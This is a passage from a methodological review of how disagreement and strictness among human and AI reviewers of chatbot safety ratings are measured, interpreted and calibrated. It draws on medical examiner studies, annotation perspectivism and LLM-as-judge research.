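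The data may be enough to estimate how strict each physician is. Twenty physicians gave about 3,300 ratings, or roughly 167 each if they shared the work equally. If the groups of five changed from case to case, a mixed-effects model could use the overlap between groups to separate each physician's strictness from the severity of the cases.

A small follow-up looked at what the physicians might have disagreed about. Another emergency physician reviewed 20 cases whose ratings covered almost the whole scale, and matched the panel's middle rating in only 6. GPT-5.4, which had seen the panel's ratings, also chose a level for each case and described the question that the decision depended on. The physician agreed with its level in 10 cases but rated its description at least 4 out of 5 in all 20.

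In one case, a person had unequal pupils after a head injury. Both the physician and the model thought the key question was whether the pupils had been unequal before the injury, but the case text left this out. The physician sent the patient to the emergency department, while the model recommended monitoring at home. This disagreement fits the HealthBench finding about missing information, but one reviewer's opinions on 20 cases chosen for extreme disagreement are only suggestive.

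The study also includes a small test of how people rate the AI answers themselves. Two of its authors recorded which of the four levels of urgency each of 132 answers conveyed. They chose the same level for 73% of the answers that both could classify. One marked 15 answers as unclear, and the other marked only one. Counting these as disagreements lowers the figure to 64%.

### Why the reviewer shares are not comparable

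Reviewer strictness accounts for 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench and probably more than half on the psychiatrists' boundaries scale. These shares depend on the whole design of each study, so we can't conclude from them that psychiatrists differ twenty times as much as other physicians.

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of cases can affect agreement figures. Six diabetes clinicians rated 288 answers to patients' questions about glucose readings, half from a chatbot and half from clinicians. Three clinicians rated each answer. The agreement ICC for overall quality was 0.272 across all answers, but only 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians' answers. The chatbot's answers scored 0.78 points higher on average, and combining the two sets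 added this gap to the variance between cases.

The psychiatrists' ICC over all eight scales was almost the same, at 0.269, but for a different reason. The ICCs for the individual scales average only 0.21. The combined figure is probably higher because average ratings differed between scales, and analyzing all the ratings together would count those differences as differences between cases.

| Study | What experts rated | Experts per case | Scale | Agreement | Strictness share |
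|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether AI answers met criteria | Usually 2 of 186 | Yes or no | Disagreed on 22.5% of cases | 2.4% |
| Jafari and colleagues | AI answers on mental health | All 3 | Eight five-point scales | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 | Not reported |
| Linzmayer and colleagues | Urgency of patients' situations | 5 of 20 | Four levels | Alpha 0.545 | Not modelled |
| Guo and colleagues | Chatbot and clinician answers on diabetes | 3 of 6 | Six five-point scales | ICC 0.272 for overall quality | Not reported |

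The type of scale has a large effect on reviewers' share of the variance. Yes-or-no judgments of a borderline case vary a great deal between physicians, even if their standards are close, and this adds to the total variance. In the physicians' examination from the previous section, examiners' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.33 logits and accounted for 12% of the variance in a model that left out the residual. HealthBench's physicians had a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, which is roughly 0.36 logits, since one logit is worth about 18 points at HealthBench's average pass rate. By this rough conversion, strictness varied by similar amounts within the two groups, but the published shares are 12% for the examiners and 2.4% for HealthBench's physicians.

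A reviewer share is also easy to confuse with an ICC, which is the share of variance that comes from cases. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast the 2.4% of variance that comes from physicians in HealthBench with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, another medical benchmark, and suggest that HealthBench's yes-or-no format may explain the gap. But the HealthBench figure closest to an ICC is the 0.39 calculated above, which is similar to MedHELM's.

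Even within one study, disagreement can depend on which AI model wrote the answers. On boundaries, the psychiatrists' ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.92 points for GPT-5's answers and 0.76 for Grok-4's. On empathy, they disagreed most about Grok-4's answers. A team that measures how much its reviewers disagree about one model's answers may therefore get different results when it replaces the model, even with the same reviewers and form.

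## When is a reviewer's difference an error, and when is it a different standard?

The methods in the earlier sections can measure how far a reviewer departs from colleagues, but not who is right. A team that adjusts a strict reviewer's scores relies on an argument with three premises:

1. All the reviewers are judging the same quantity.
2. The panel's average is the right reference standard for that quantity.
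3. The reviewer's difference from the average is stable, so past ratings show how much to adjust new ones.

If all three are true, the difference is an error and the team should remove it.

The argument for treating a difference between reviewers as an error is strongest when the reviewers are interchangeable professionals. If one physician would block a chatbot's answer and an equally qualified colleague would pass it, what the user reads depends on which of them reviewed it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call such variation noise, and it is hard to defend to the user even if both physicians have good reasons.

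Researchers who label data for machine learning have developed an opposing view called perspectivism, which holds that some disagreement carries information. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be valid. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, which keeps each person's labels instead of only an average, from strong perspectivism, which also uses the disagreement to train and evaluate models.

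### Are the reviewers judging the same thing?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of labelling project. In a prescriptive project, annotators apply one standard set out in guidelines, so a departure from the guidelines is an error. A descriptive project records what different people believe, so removing their differences would discard the information it was meant to collect. If a safety team asks reviewers how harmful an answer is and gives them no guidelines, it is collecting personal views and can't later treat differences between them as errors in applying a shared standard.

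Even small changes in the question can change people's judgments. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that banned those features. They were less likely to say the outfit broke the dress code than to say it had the features. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a high score will block an answer may score that answer lower than one who thinks the score is only for research.

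Reviewers can also follow different rules without realising it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease. For one condition, some of them looked for fatty deposits in a wider area of the retina than the protocol specified. They would have seemed strict because they were applying a different definition. The group returned to the protocol's definition once discussion revealed the difference.

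### Is the panel's average the right standard?

If a team treats the panel's average as the truth, any reviewer whose ratings are far from it is biased in the statistical sense. Fleisig and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the reviewer prejudiced or mistaken. An annotator from a community that a comment attacks may understand the comment better than the rest of the panel, and in that case the annotator's rating is more accurate than the average.

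Suppose five reviewers rate ten chatbot answers from 0 to 10 and agree about eight of them. The other two answers recommend a combination of drugs that only one reviewer, a pharmacist, recognises as dangerous. She gives both an 8, and her colleagues give both a 3. Her average is one point higher than theirs, so she looks slightly strict.

Subtracting that point makes her ratings of the eight ordinary answers a point too low and lowers the panel's average for the two dangerous answers from 4 to 3.8. Averaging does much more harm than this correction, because if the developer blocks answers that average 6 or more, both dangerous answers get through even when her ratings aren't corrected.

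The retina study shows that a majority can overrule a specialist who is right. Individual specialists detected between 74.4% and 82.1% of the images with moderate or worse disease, and a majority of the three detected 88.1%. The specialists found the remaining 11.9% only by discussing their disagreements, and discussion raised grades more often than it lowered them. They discussed only images they had graded differently, so even this standard would omit disease that all three overlooked.

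But a lone dissenter is often wrong. The table compares the retina specialists with the hypothetical reviewers of hospital deaths from the section on medicine, assuming three reviewers make independent errors and only one flags a case.

| | Retina specialists | Reviewers of hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that are truly positive | 20% (assumed) | 2% |
| Positive cases that one reviewer flags | 78% | 80% |
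| Negative cases that one reviewer flags | 1% | 4% |
| Chance that a lone flag is right | 49% | 2% |

When only one reviewer flags a case, the flag is much more credible if that reviewer rarely raises false alarms and the problem is fairly common. A team can estimate these rates from cases with a trusted reference standard, then decide which lone flags deserve a second look before averaging the ratings.

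### Does a stable difference deserve correction?

Ratings can be corrected for a reviewer's difference only if the difference is persistent, but perspectivists treat persistence as evidence that the reviewer has a different standard. In a case study by Chew and colleagues, certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other's interpretations. The paper argues that such patterns make it harder to defend the idea of a single shared truth.

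We can't tell from the stability of a reviewer's difference whether it is an error or a different standard. A reviewer who misread the guidelines on her first day may apply her misreading consistently for years, and a colleague with a well-founded but unusual view of risk will be just as consistent.

In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated the same chatbot answers using different clinical frameworks. The researchers argue that averaging their ratings is a policy choice, because it creates a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. The choice affects some users more than others, since strict limits on what a chatbot may discuss could drive away people who have no other support, while loose limits could fail people in a crisis who need to be referred to professional help.

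This is a good argument for choosing the standard openly, but not for leaving the ratings uncorrected. If only one psychiatrist rates each answer and the ratings aren't corrected, users face different policies depending on who rated the answer.

Perspectivism has practical problems too. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has learned many people's opinions usually still has to produce one output, and that researchers have few ways to judge that output except against an averaged label. Careless labelling can also look like a minority opinion. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes this as a recognised limitation of learning from disagreement, because sloppy labels and missing information are hard to detect. A partial solution is to include some cases on which the team would accept only one answer.

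Some perspectivist models try to predict each annotator's ratings separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several classes of these models and found that they generally work better for annotators who agree with others. They therefore tend to do worst on the unusual reviewers whose ratings perspectivists most want to preserve.

### How the reference standard changes the result

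Researchers at Google have measured how well different groups' safety ratings track severity. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, start from the idea that each reviewer *j* has a perception function, *f_j*:

*severity that reviewer j perceives = f_j(true severity)*

The more severe a case seems to a reviewer, the more likely they are to give it a high score. The study assumes that perceived severity rises with true severity for every reviewer, though it doesn't put all reviewers' perceptions on one common scale, as the graded response model does. Strictly applied, this assumption means all reviewers would rank cases in the same order, apart from ties and random variation. But the study interprets some of its results as evidence that groups perceive severity differently, which fits a looser version of the model better.

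Nobody can observe true severity, so the study uses a reference standard that sorts cases into safe and unsafe. It then calculates two measures, each between 0 and 1.

Monotonic precision area measures whether higher scores mean more severe cases. The precision of a score is the share of cases with that score that the reference calls unsafe. Each score *s* contributes:

*sum over every lower score i of [precision(s) − highest precision at any score up to i]*

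The analyst adds up these contributions and divides by the largest possible total.

Weighted recall area measures how well a reviewer separates unsafe cases from safe ones. For each score, the analyst multiplies the share of unsafe cases that received that score by the share of safe cases that received a lower one, then adds up the results. The total is the chance that the reviewer gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

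Suppose reviewers A and B rate the same twenty answers from 0 to 2, and ten of the answers are unsafe according to the reference. B's ratings are the same as A's, but with the 1s and 2s swapped.

| Score | A: safe answers | A: unsafe answers | A: precision | B: safe answers | B: unsafe answers | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
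| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The largest possible total for the first measure on a three-point scale is 2, so reviewer A's results are:

*monotonic precision area = [(0.6 − 0.2) + (1.0 − 0.2) + (1.0 − 0.6)] / 2 = 0.8*

*weighted recall area = 0.8 × 0.3 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.74*

For reviewer B, they are:

*monotonic precision area = [(1.0 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 1.0)] / 2 = 0.4*

*weighted recall area = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64*

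Reviewer B separates safe from unsafe answers nearly as well as Reviewer A, but B's top score is a less reliable sign of danger than B's middle score.

Suppose a different reference standard reclassifies four of the twenty answers. Under this standard, all five answers that A rated 1 are unsafe, but only three of the five that A rated 2 are. The two reviewers' results then swap, and B looks like the better reviewer even though neither has changed a rating.

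Similarly, in Mishra and colleagues' data, which groups ranked lowest depended on the reference they were judged against. Crowd raters from 30 groups, defined by ethnicity, age and gender, scored AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The analysis used each group's most common score for an image. Latinx and East-Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area when judged against experts who followed set guidelines, although their weighted recall area was similar to other groups'. Black groups were lowest on both measures when judged against the rest of the crowd.

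A group's responsiveness to severity can only be judged against a particular reference standard's definition of severity. The study suggests that the crowd may perceive harm differently from historically marginalised groups, and that the experts' guidelines may have covered those groups' concerns better. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

Differences between groups also varied by type of harm. For sexual images, Latinx raters had the lowest monotonic precision area of the five ethnic groups when measured against the experts' judgments (0.34, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 for the others). For biased images, they ranked highest on the study's two measures combined, though by a small margin.

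The groups are also only rough categories. On the study's measure, agreement was 0.257 among Black raters and 0.230 between them and everyone else. For East-Asian raters, it was 0.233 and 0.237, so they agreed with each other no more than with other raters. Treating a group as though all its members perceived cases the same way hides most of the disagreement.

Monotonic precision area can also fall because raters habitually skip some points on the scale, which doesn't reflect a view about harm. Mishra and colleagues say that the measures can't explain why groups differ, and that developers shouldn't use them to exclude low-scoring groups.

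### Tests that help to tell them apart

A reviewer who rates the same case differently the second time probably isn't applying a settled standard to it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) propose comparing how much raters agree with each other with how consistent each rater is over time. If raters disagree with each other but are each consistent, they probably have different perspectives. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the case may be ambiguous or the ratings may be poor quality.

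The researchers had 16 crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four language tasks, then label the same texts again two weeks later. Pairs of workers agreed 66.7% of the time, and a worker agreed with their own earlier label 74.2% of the time. By the same reasoning as for the pathologists' repeat diagnoses, a shared standard would have removed only about a quarter of the disagreement between workers. Both agreement rates are probably lower than usual because the researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

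The method did not separate subjective texts from ambiguous ones. Two researchers classified the texts by reading them, and their classifications had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The researchers also often disagreed with each other. Repeat ratings can therefore rule out a settled standard, but a reviewer who rates consistently may still be repeating an error.

**Reasons given before discussion.** *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and to give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether each reason made sense, without knowing who had written it. The study counts a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejects all their own reasons for it.

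Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect, after the researchers removed these errors. When they instead kept only the labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted, it reached 0.69, though that rise is partly automatic because the rule favours popular labels. Pairs still had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels each under that rule, so some of the disagreement was not error by either definition.

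The two definitions can conflict. According to one passage, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and an annotator decided that this contradicted a price of up to $5. The annotator later rejected that reason, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

Reasons are also limited as evidence, because people often misdescribe how they reach a judgment, and a persuasive explanation can defend a bad rating. Asking for reasons may also change the rating. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) found that asking annotators to reflect on their own position slightly shifted some of their views. Matching ratings need checking too. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently in about 13% of the dataset.

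If reviewers disagree about how likely harm is, later outcomes can show whose predictions were better, as missed pneumonia did for the radiologists. This test doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. But outcomes can't settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one serious injury, because that is a question of values.

Outcomes are also hard to collect for chatbot answers, especially those that a strict reviewer blocks. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that a reassuring answer might seem supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said that the same answer could help one patient and harm another.

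If a difference disappears when the team defines the rubric's terms more clearly, the wording probably caused it. Krause and colleagues report that many of the specialists' disagreements ended once they agreed on more precise boundaries between grades. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) treats overlapping categories and restrictive forms as sources of disagreement that better design can reduce, but notes that in many cases disagreement also stems from annotators' identities. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends recording which guideline each label relies on, which would show whether two reviewers applied different rules or applied the same rule differently.

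Agreement on a rubric doesn't make the rubric right. *MAPLES-DR* (2024) regraded 198 retina photographs from an older dataset. The new rules required at least four haemorrhages for a grade that the old rules gave for one haemorrhage or five microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). Reviewers using different rules could each be consistent and still give the same eye different grades. Reviewers may also agree because they want to fit in, and Jafari and colleagues warn that long calibration sessions can measure conformity.

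The psychiatrists still disagreed after calibration about how clearly answers explained the AI's limits, but the scale's wording was ambiguous, so this was an incomplete test of whether they held different standards. A better form could ask separately whether the answer says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both facts. If they still disagreed about how much it matters when either statement is missing, that would be much stronger evidence of a different standard.

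## How can reviewers of AI systems be calibrated?

Calibration means bringing reviewers' ratings onto one standard. A safety team must first decide which standard it wants. It can then train the reviewers, adjust their scores or reword the rating form, and average more ratings per case to reduce the remaining disagreement. Each remedy affects only some of the terms in the rating equation, so the team should measure the terms before choosing.

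### A procedure for a safety team

Suppose a team rates chatbot answers for severity of harm from 0 to 10. It could proceed as follows:

1. Define the quantity and the action that each level triggers. The form might ask how badly the answer would hurt a typical user who followed it, and state that the developer releases answers rated below 4, rewrites those rated 4 or 5, and escalates those rated 6 or more to a senior clinician. The team should also write down how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false alarm.
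2. Choose anchor cases across the whole range, with many near the threshold. Of 40 anchors, 20 might be answers that the team expects to score between 5 and 7, where a single point changes the action. The rest should include very mild and very dangerous answers, and every common type of question. To measure accuracy as well as agreement, the team also needs a reference rating for each anchor, from a guideline or a separate expert panel.
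3. Collect independent ratings. Reviewers rate the anchors without seeing the reference ratings or each other's scores, and preferably without knowing which cases are anchors. In a later session, each reviewer rates about ten of them again.
4. Fit a mixed-effects model, or an ordinal model if the steps on the scale are clearly unequal. The team should also check that reviewers use every rating category, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* does for its human and AI raters.
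5. Inspect each reviewer's strictness, the cases on which they depart from their usual level, and the consistency of their repeat ratings. Someone should read the answers behind the largest departures, because the reviewer may have noticed a danger that the others missed.
6. Choose a remedy for the largest component.

Training or score adjustment can reduce differences in strictness. If the interaction between reviewers and cases is larger than these differences, the team should look for a feature that explains it, such as a missing disclaimer, and add a rule for that feature to the rubric. More reviewers per case will help if no feature explains the interaction, or if individual reviewers are inconsistent over time. When reviewers agree with each other but not with the reference ratings, only training or a better guideline will help.

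The table shows the estimated effects of several remedies in the worked example from the earlier sections, where the variances were 0.67 for strictness, 0.93 for interaction and 0.40 for occasion.

| Remedy | Error variance | Typical error (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| The same reviewer rates each case twice | 1.80 | 1.34 |
| Strictness adjustment based on four shared cases | 1.55 | 1.25 |
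| A clearer rubric that halves the interaction | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| Perfect strictness adjustment | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| A second reviewer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A second reviewer helps most because averaging reduces all three components, but it doubles the cost of reviewing each case. The effect of the rubric's new wording is an assumption, and a team would have to repeat the exercise with that wording to measure it.

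### How to adjust a score

Suppose a reviewer averages 1 point above the panel on four shared cases. Some of that point is probably chance, because four cases are few. Shrinkage reduces the estimate according to how much data supports it:

*shrinkage factor = reviewer variance / (reviewer variance + residual variance / shared cases)*

*= 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.33 / 4) = 0.67*

The factor equals the reviewer variance here only by coincidence. The reviewer's estimated strictness is 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 points, so a new rating of 6 becomes 5.33, which is below the escalation threshold of 6.

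| Shared cases | Shrinkage factor | Adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 5.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 5.33 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 5.09 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 5.02 |

The formula treats the panel's average as exact. If the panel has only three or four members, its average contains error too, and the estimate should shrink further. A mixed-effects model accounts for this automatically.

### When an adjustment cancels a true alarm

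The reviewer in the example would have escalated the answer without the adjustment, but not with it. However, the adjusted rating of 5.33 is uncertain. Her true strictness could easily differ from 0.67 (standard deviation 0.47), and the new rating has its own residual (standard deviation 1.15), so the combined standard deviation is 1.25. If the errors follow a bell curve and the team knows nothing else about the answer, there is a 30% chance that it deserves a 6 or more.

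Whether the team should still escalate the answer depends on how bad it judged a miss to be, compared with a false alarm, in step 1. If a miss is *k* times as bad, escalation is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*). If the two errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50%, and the team does not need to escalate the answer. The radiologists in the pneumonia study acted as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 13%. At that ratio, the team should escalate this answer and any other with an adjusted score above about 4.6. A team that has already lowered its threshold because misses are worse should not lower it again for the same reason.

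A simpler safeguard is to send an answer to a second reviewer whenever its original rating reaches the threshold but its adjusted rating doesn't. The team can still use adjusted scores to compare chatbots or estimate average harm, because neither task involves deciding whether to flag a particular answer.

The team should store the original rating beside the adjusted one. It will need the originals to recalculate the adjustments as more anchor ratings come in, and to check after an incident what the reviewer reported. Training can also make an old adjustment wrong. If the reviewer learns that she is strict and starts giving 5.33 to answers she used to rate 6, subtracting another 0.67 would correct for her strictness twice.

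### What adjustment leaves in place

Subtracting a reviewer's average strictness does not correct for interaction between reviewer and case. Suppose a toxicologist rates answers that mention a drug dose two points higher than her colleagues do, but otherwise agrees with them. If a tenth of the anchors mention a dose, she averages 0.2 points above the panel. Subtracting 0.2 from all her ratings leaves the dose answers 1.8 points above her colleagues' ratings and puts all the others 0.2 below. Adjusting for strictness would also help very little in HealthBench, where strictness explains hardly any of the disagreement.

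Adjustment can add error. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated medical examinations in which different groups of examiners marked different students. Participating examiners also marked a few shared videos, which served as anchor cases. A Rasch model then estimated how strict each group was and adjusted the students' scores. The researchers had generated the students' true scores, so they could check whether the adjustment brought the marks closer to them.

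When the groups had no underlying difference in strictness, adjustment improved accuracy only slightly or made it worse, because the model was mostly correcting for chance differences. When the difference between two schools was 20%, the largest in the study, adjustment cut the error by up to 71% and made scores more accurate for up to 93% of students. In the simulation, the abler students had the stricter examiners, so the two schools' raw averages looked alike. Raw scores are especially misleading in that situation, so the benefit would be smaller in others. A team should therefore check that its reviewers differ by more than chance before adjusting their ratings.

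The effect on real decisions also varies. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, used the method in one medical school's examination, where adjustment changed the pass or fail result for up to 16% of students, depending on the pass mark. In a later examination across several sites, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023), in *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, found that adjustment moved 26.9% of students by at least a tenth of the ranking but changed only one student's result. Few results change when few candidates are near the pass mark. Nobody knows these students' true scores, so the number of changed results doesn't show how many of the changes were right.

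### Does training make medical examiners more accurate?

Training can increase agreement between reviewers without making them more accurate, and studies often report only one of the two.

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found inconsistent effects. Most tested "frame-of-reference" training, in which examiners score example performances, compare their scores with colleagues' or an expert panel's, and discuss the differences. The table shows five studies from the review that had an untrained comparison group: Newble and colleagues (1980), Weitz and colleagues (2014), Robertson and colleagues (2018), Watari and colleagues (2023), and *Determining the influence of video based benchmarking VBB on examiner variability* (Yeates and colleagues, 2026). A dash means the review's summary gives no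 result.

| Study | Examiners and training | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newble | 18 examiners; none, 30 minutes or 2.5 hours | No significant gain after two months | – |
| Weitz | 21 physicians; 90-minute workshop or none | – | No measurable gain; trained examiners were stricter |
| Robertson | Randomised; video training or none | Higher, but not significantly | – |
| Watari | 36 physical therapists; two 90-minute discussions or an explanation of the form | – | Higher, and still higher a month later |
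| Yeates (2026) | 171 examiners, randomised; 35-minute session or none | Less variation among outlying examiners | No overall gain; better on borderline performances |

The 2026 trial is the most informative because it was large and randomised and covered 12 UK medical schools. Examiners in the training group watched an excellent and a borderline performance, learned how an expert panel had scored them, and discussed the reasons. Both groups then scored two new performances of the same task. The training had no significant effect on the trial's main outcome, which Thampy and colleagues call accuracy in one place and variability in another.

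The gain on borderline performances was a secondary result and so is weaker evidence, but it matters because a small error changes the decision in those cases. In Watari's study, training didn't help examiners who were already accurate. A team with limited time could therefore concentrate on cases near its threshold and on its most unusual reviewers.

Training also made examiners stricter in several studies. If it did the same to safety reviewers, they would flag more answers, and the team would need reference ratings to tell whether the extra flags were correct.

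Studies without a comparison group can look more impressive. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, agreement between raters (intraclass correlation) rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training, and accuracy, measured as exact agreement with an expert's ratings, rose by 36%. Practice with the form may explain part of the gain.

Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, interviewed examiners after a session with benchmark videos. According to Thampy and colleagues' summary, examiners thought less carefully about a performance when they knew the panel's reference score in advance, and some dismissed the score when its justification didn't convince them. Reviewers should therefore commit to a rating before they see the reference rating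 and the reasons for it.

Some programmes train examiners until they reach a set standard. Sinz and colleagues trained anaesthesiologists for two days and then individually, using 24 videos with consensus ratings, until each rater matched the consensus exactly on one measure and came within a point of it on another. The raters in one of the study's groups still seemed to differ considerably in strictness, as described earlier, so a team should keep measuring differences between its reviewers after they pass the training.

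### What is known about training people who review AI

Trials like these involving people who review AI answers are hard to find. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) describes a typical programme, in which annotators who judged AI feedback on stories completed a tutorial and had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. After every batch, the researchers checked each annotator's agreement with others and time spent per story, and they replaced about 360 responses from annotators who failed these checks. The study had no untrained group, so we don't know how much the tutorial or the checks improved accuracy. Checking agreement can also remove careful annotators who disagree with a mistaken majority.

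*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that tested a change in the task rather than training. People checked labels that an AI system had assigned to tables of emissions data. Their accuracy was 68% when they had to correct the AI's errors and 66% when they did not, a small but statistically significant difference. People with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors.

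The study in which psychiatrists still disagreed after a calibration session had no untrained group either. A useful trial would randomly assign reviewers to receive training or not, then have both groups rate new answers that already have reference ratings. It should report agreement among reviewers separately from accuracy against the reference ratings.

### AI judges have their own strictness

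Many developers now use AI models to score other models' answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticises the common assumption that such scores measure quality directly, and argues for modelling quality and the judge's tendencies together.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured these tendencies in 12 models. Each model scored 977 Portuguese student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below, a 219-point range. But the models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who compared only correlations would have missed this difference in strictness.

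On a set of English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores among eleven models was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the task, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. A range over eleven models will naturally be wider than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times that of the human pair.

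Running the same judge repeatedly is a poor remedy. Sunkavalli's variance components imply that unlimited repeat runs would remove about 19% of the variance among the models' scores for the same essay, while a perfect correction for strictness would remove about 42%.

In an unplanned follow-up, Sunkavalli adjusted each judge using essays with human scores, called anchor essays, and tested the result on other essays. Without adjustment, the judges' typical error was 191 points. Correcting each judge's scores for their average difference from the human scores reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays, which this correction cannot remove.

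The adjustment also reduced wrongful fails but increased wrongful passes. At a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After adjustment based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Total errors fell by more than half, but if passing an essay corresponds to approving a chatbot's answer, the adjusted judge would approve far more dangerous answers.

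These adjustments may not carry over to another task. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed the judges' strictness on the same essays by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the English instructions changed the order of the judges considerably. The study is a single author's preprint about essays, and its human scores for the Portuguese essays came from online correction services, so its exact figures may not apply to safety ratings.

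### Does a rubric calibrate an AI judge?

Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, tested how a detailed rubric affects scoring by AI judges. Four open models wrote treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, and the same four models scored them from 0 to 100. In half of the 82,944 scoring sessions, the judge received a rubric for that patient, which three diabetologists had checked. In the other half, it relied on its own medical knowledge.

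| | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, by question | 74 to 78 | 27 to 66 |
| Advantage of recommendations written with reference documents | 10 to 17 points | 20 to 72 points |
| Effect of telling the judge to be strict instead of lenient | 1.3 to 3.5 points lower | 4.2 to 8.2 points lower |

The rubric made it much easier to tell the two kinds of recommendation apart. Without it, telling a judge to be strict had little effect.

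The rubric also changed the judges' relative strictness. Without it, Gemma-4 scored recommendations 11.5 to 14.7 points higher than Qwen-3.5, depending on the question. With it, Gemma-4's scores ranged from 1.1 points higher to 7.1 points lower. An adjustment calculated without the rubric would therefore make the judges' scores less comparable once the developer introduced it.

These results show that the rubric separates the recommendations' scores more widely, but not that the scores are more accurate, because no clinicians scored the same recommendations. Part of the effect may also come from the different scoring formats. With the rubric, the judge scored each required element 0, 1 or 2, and a formula combined those scores. Without it, the judge chose a single number. The lead author runs a medical AI company that uses the framework in its internal research, although the study doesn't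 evaluate a product.

### A calibrated jury of three models

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with physicians. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases from South African public hospitals and agreed on their own diagnoses. They then scored 330 diagnoses, made by AI models and ward doctors, from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including patient safety. A "jury" of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses, using the panels' diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer. The jury's score was the average of the three models' scores.

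The jury was consistently stricter than the panels, by 0.93 points for safety and up to 1.3 points for the list of alternative diagnoses. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. For example, if the panels give an average of 3 to diagnoses that a model scores 2, the curve turns a 2 into a 3. The size of the correction can vary along the scale, but a diagnosis with a higher raw score never ends up below one with a lower raw score.

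| Patient safety score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the panels | 0.93 points lower | 0.00 |
| Typical error | 1.7 points | 1.33 points |
| Rank correlation with the panels | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Calibration removed the average difference but hardly affected the ranking, so most of the jury's disagreement with the panels remained.

The study also counted severe errors, in which the panel rated a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another evaluator rated it at least 3 points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the diagnoses that the panels considered dangerous. A second set of physician panels, which saw the same information as the jury, made it on 16.7%. But the second set scored only 30 diagnoses, so its rate comes from a few errors.

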